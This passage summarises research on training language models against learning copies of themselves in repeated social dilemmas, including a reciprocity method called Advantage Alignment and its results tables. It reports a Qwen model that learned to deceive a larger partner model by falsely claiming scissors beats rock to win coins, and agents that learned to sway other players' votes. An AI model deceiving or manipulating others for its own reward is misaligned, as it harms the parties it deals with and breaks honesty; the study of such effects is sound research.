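In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves that were also learning. They rewarded each player only for its own points, and every family ended up playing greedily in all three games.

One of the games Piche and colleagues used was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they didn't name, with the choices labelled A and B. All the models at first earned more than they would have from constant defection, but gradually defected more as training went on. Most of the games had a fixed length, in which case backward induction favours defection. The results were no different when the length was random, so knowing which round was last probably didn't cause the shift.

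*CoopEval* points to earlier research in which agents that learned independently in one-shot dilemmas also tended to defect, since defection is the dominant strategy. In a repeated game, a model gains from cooperating only if its partner already rewards cooperation and punishes defection. If neither copy does so reliably, each can earn more by defecting, and the standard training method reinforces whatever earned more, without accounting for how the partner will learn from the experience.

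Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, shows how many points players can lose this way. Two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the roles vary from round to round. Each player sees only their own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand determines who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, they average 50 each.

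Piche and colleagues trained Qwen models by rewarding them for their own points. These models learned to tell each other the truth about their hands but still ask for all the coins, and they averaged 27.5. Models rewarded for the sum of both players' points averaged 49.9, almost the maximum. Both groups played the same games, so the difference in reward explains why only the second group shared.

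However, models trained to maximize the group's points did badly when paired with models trained to maximize their own. They averaged 17.5 points, while their partners averaged 50.6, and they would have scored higher by being greedy too. An agent trained for the good of the group may therefore work well with similar agents but badly in a market with agents that other companies have trained.

Training a model on its own points also led to deception when the partner was easier to fool. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that was set to low reasoning effort and did not learn during the games. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. The training did not reward lying directly, but lying earned points. Qwen's earnings rose while its partner's fell, and a single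 run against GPT-5 Nano showed a similar pattern.

### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted a model that would cooperate without letting others exploit it. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's *advantage* is how much better the result was than the average in comparable games. Ordinary training uses only the player's own advantage. Leaving out the discounting of earlier and later rounds, the new weight is:

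weight = own advantage now + *β* × (sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage now

The constant *β* sets the strength of the added term. Training reinforces actions that also benefit the partner if the player has been doing well (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the partner if the player has been doing badly (a negative sum). Over many games, this teaches the model to return good treatment and punish bad treatment, although its own objective is still to earn points.

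The table shows the average points in Trust-and-Split for a Qwen model trained in this way, alongside the models trained with simpler rewards.

| Player and partner | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Own points, with own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group's points, with group's points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Group's points, with own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocity, with reciprocity | 41.6 | 41.6 |
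| Reciprocity, with own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocity, with group's points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocal models gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy partners. They took advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally, so they were not entirely fair. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with cooperators and, after losing the first round to defectors, defected against them.

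Training a model on its own payoff doesn't always produce defection. Piche and colleagues stopped a trained reciprocal model from learning further, then trained a new model against it, rewarding the new model only for its own points. The new model learned to cooperate. The same kind of training had taught a model to lie when its partner was GPT-OSS, but the reciprocal partner made exploitation unprofitable, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

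Advantage Alignment was less reliable than the averages suggest. Two of the eight runs produced greedy models. All the successful runs used models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs failed and produced malformed output. The method also requires the partner's rewards during training, which a company may not have if someone else owns the partner.

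*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) supports the view that the effect of this kind of training depends on what the reward measures. The study trained agents on games such as Avalon, in which players try to work out each other's hidden roles. The agents became particularly good at inferring roles and predicting decisions, and they learned to influence other players' votes when the reward measured that influence. These games aren't social dilemmas, so the results don't show whether better social reasoning makes agents more or less cooperative.

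Models trained on payoffs also differ from economics students in that nobody teaches them a theory or asks them to predict what a rational player would do. Training reinforces whatever choices earned a reward, so it resembles a job that pays by results more than a course. Recon was trained on economics, but it had almost no cooperation to lose. The models that clearly became less cooperative had learned from examples of selfish choices or from rewards for scoring points for themselves.
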